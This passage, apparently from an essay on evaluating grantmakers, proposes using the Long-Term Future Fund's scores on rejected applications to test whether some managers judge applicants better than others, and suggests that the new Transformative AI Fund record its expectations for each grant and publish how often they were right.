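The Long-Term Future Fund's files are the most urgent to analyse, because its managers are moving on. Their scores cover rejected applications too, so somebody could use them to test Parikh's view that the record reflects particular people's judgement. If he is right, some managers' scores should predict applicants' later work much better than others', even among applicants who never got a grant. Donors to Lightcone Commons choose which evaluators to follow and how closely, and at least two of those evaluators come from the old fund, so donors could use the answer immediately. The analysis wouldn't need to name any applicant, which avoids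 the harm that worried Sempere.

The Transformative AI Fund has no such history and can collect the right data from the start. It has promised quarterly reports with an assessment of impact, the first before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge it by these reports. By 1 November, none of its grants had appeared in the public database. For each grant, it could write down what result it expects and what would make it fund the person again, and publish how often its expectations were right.
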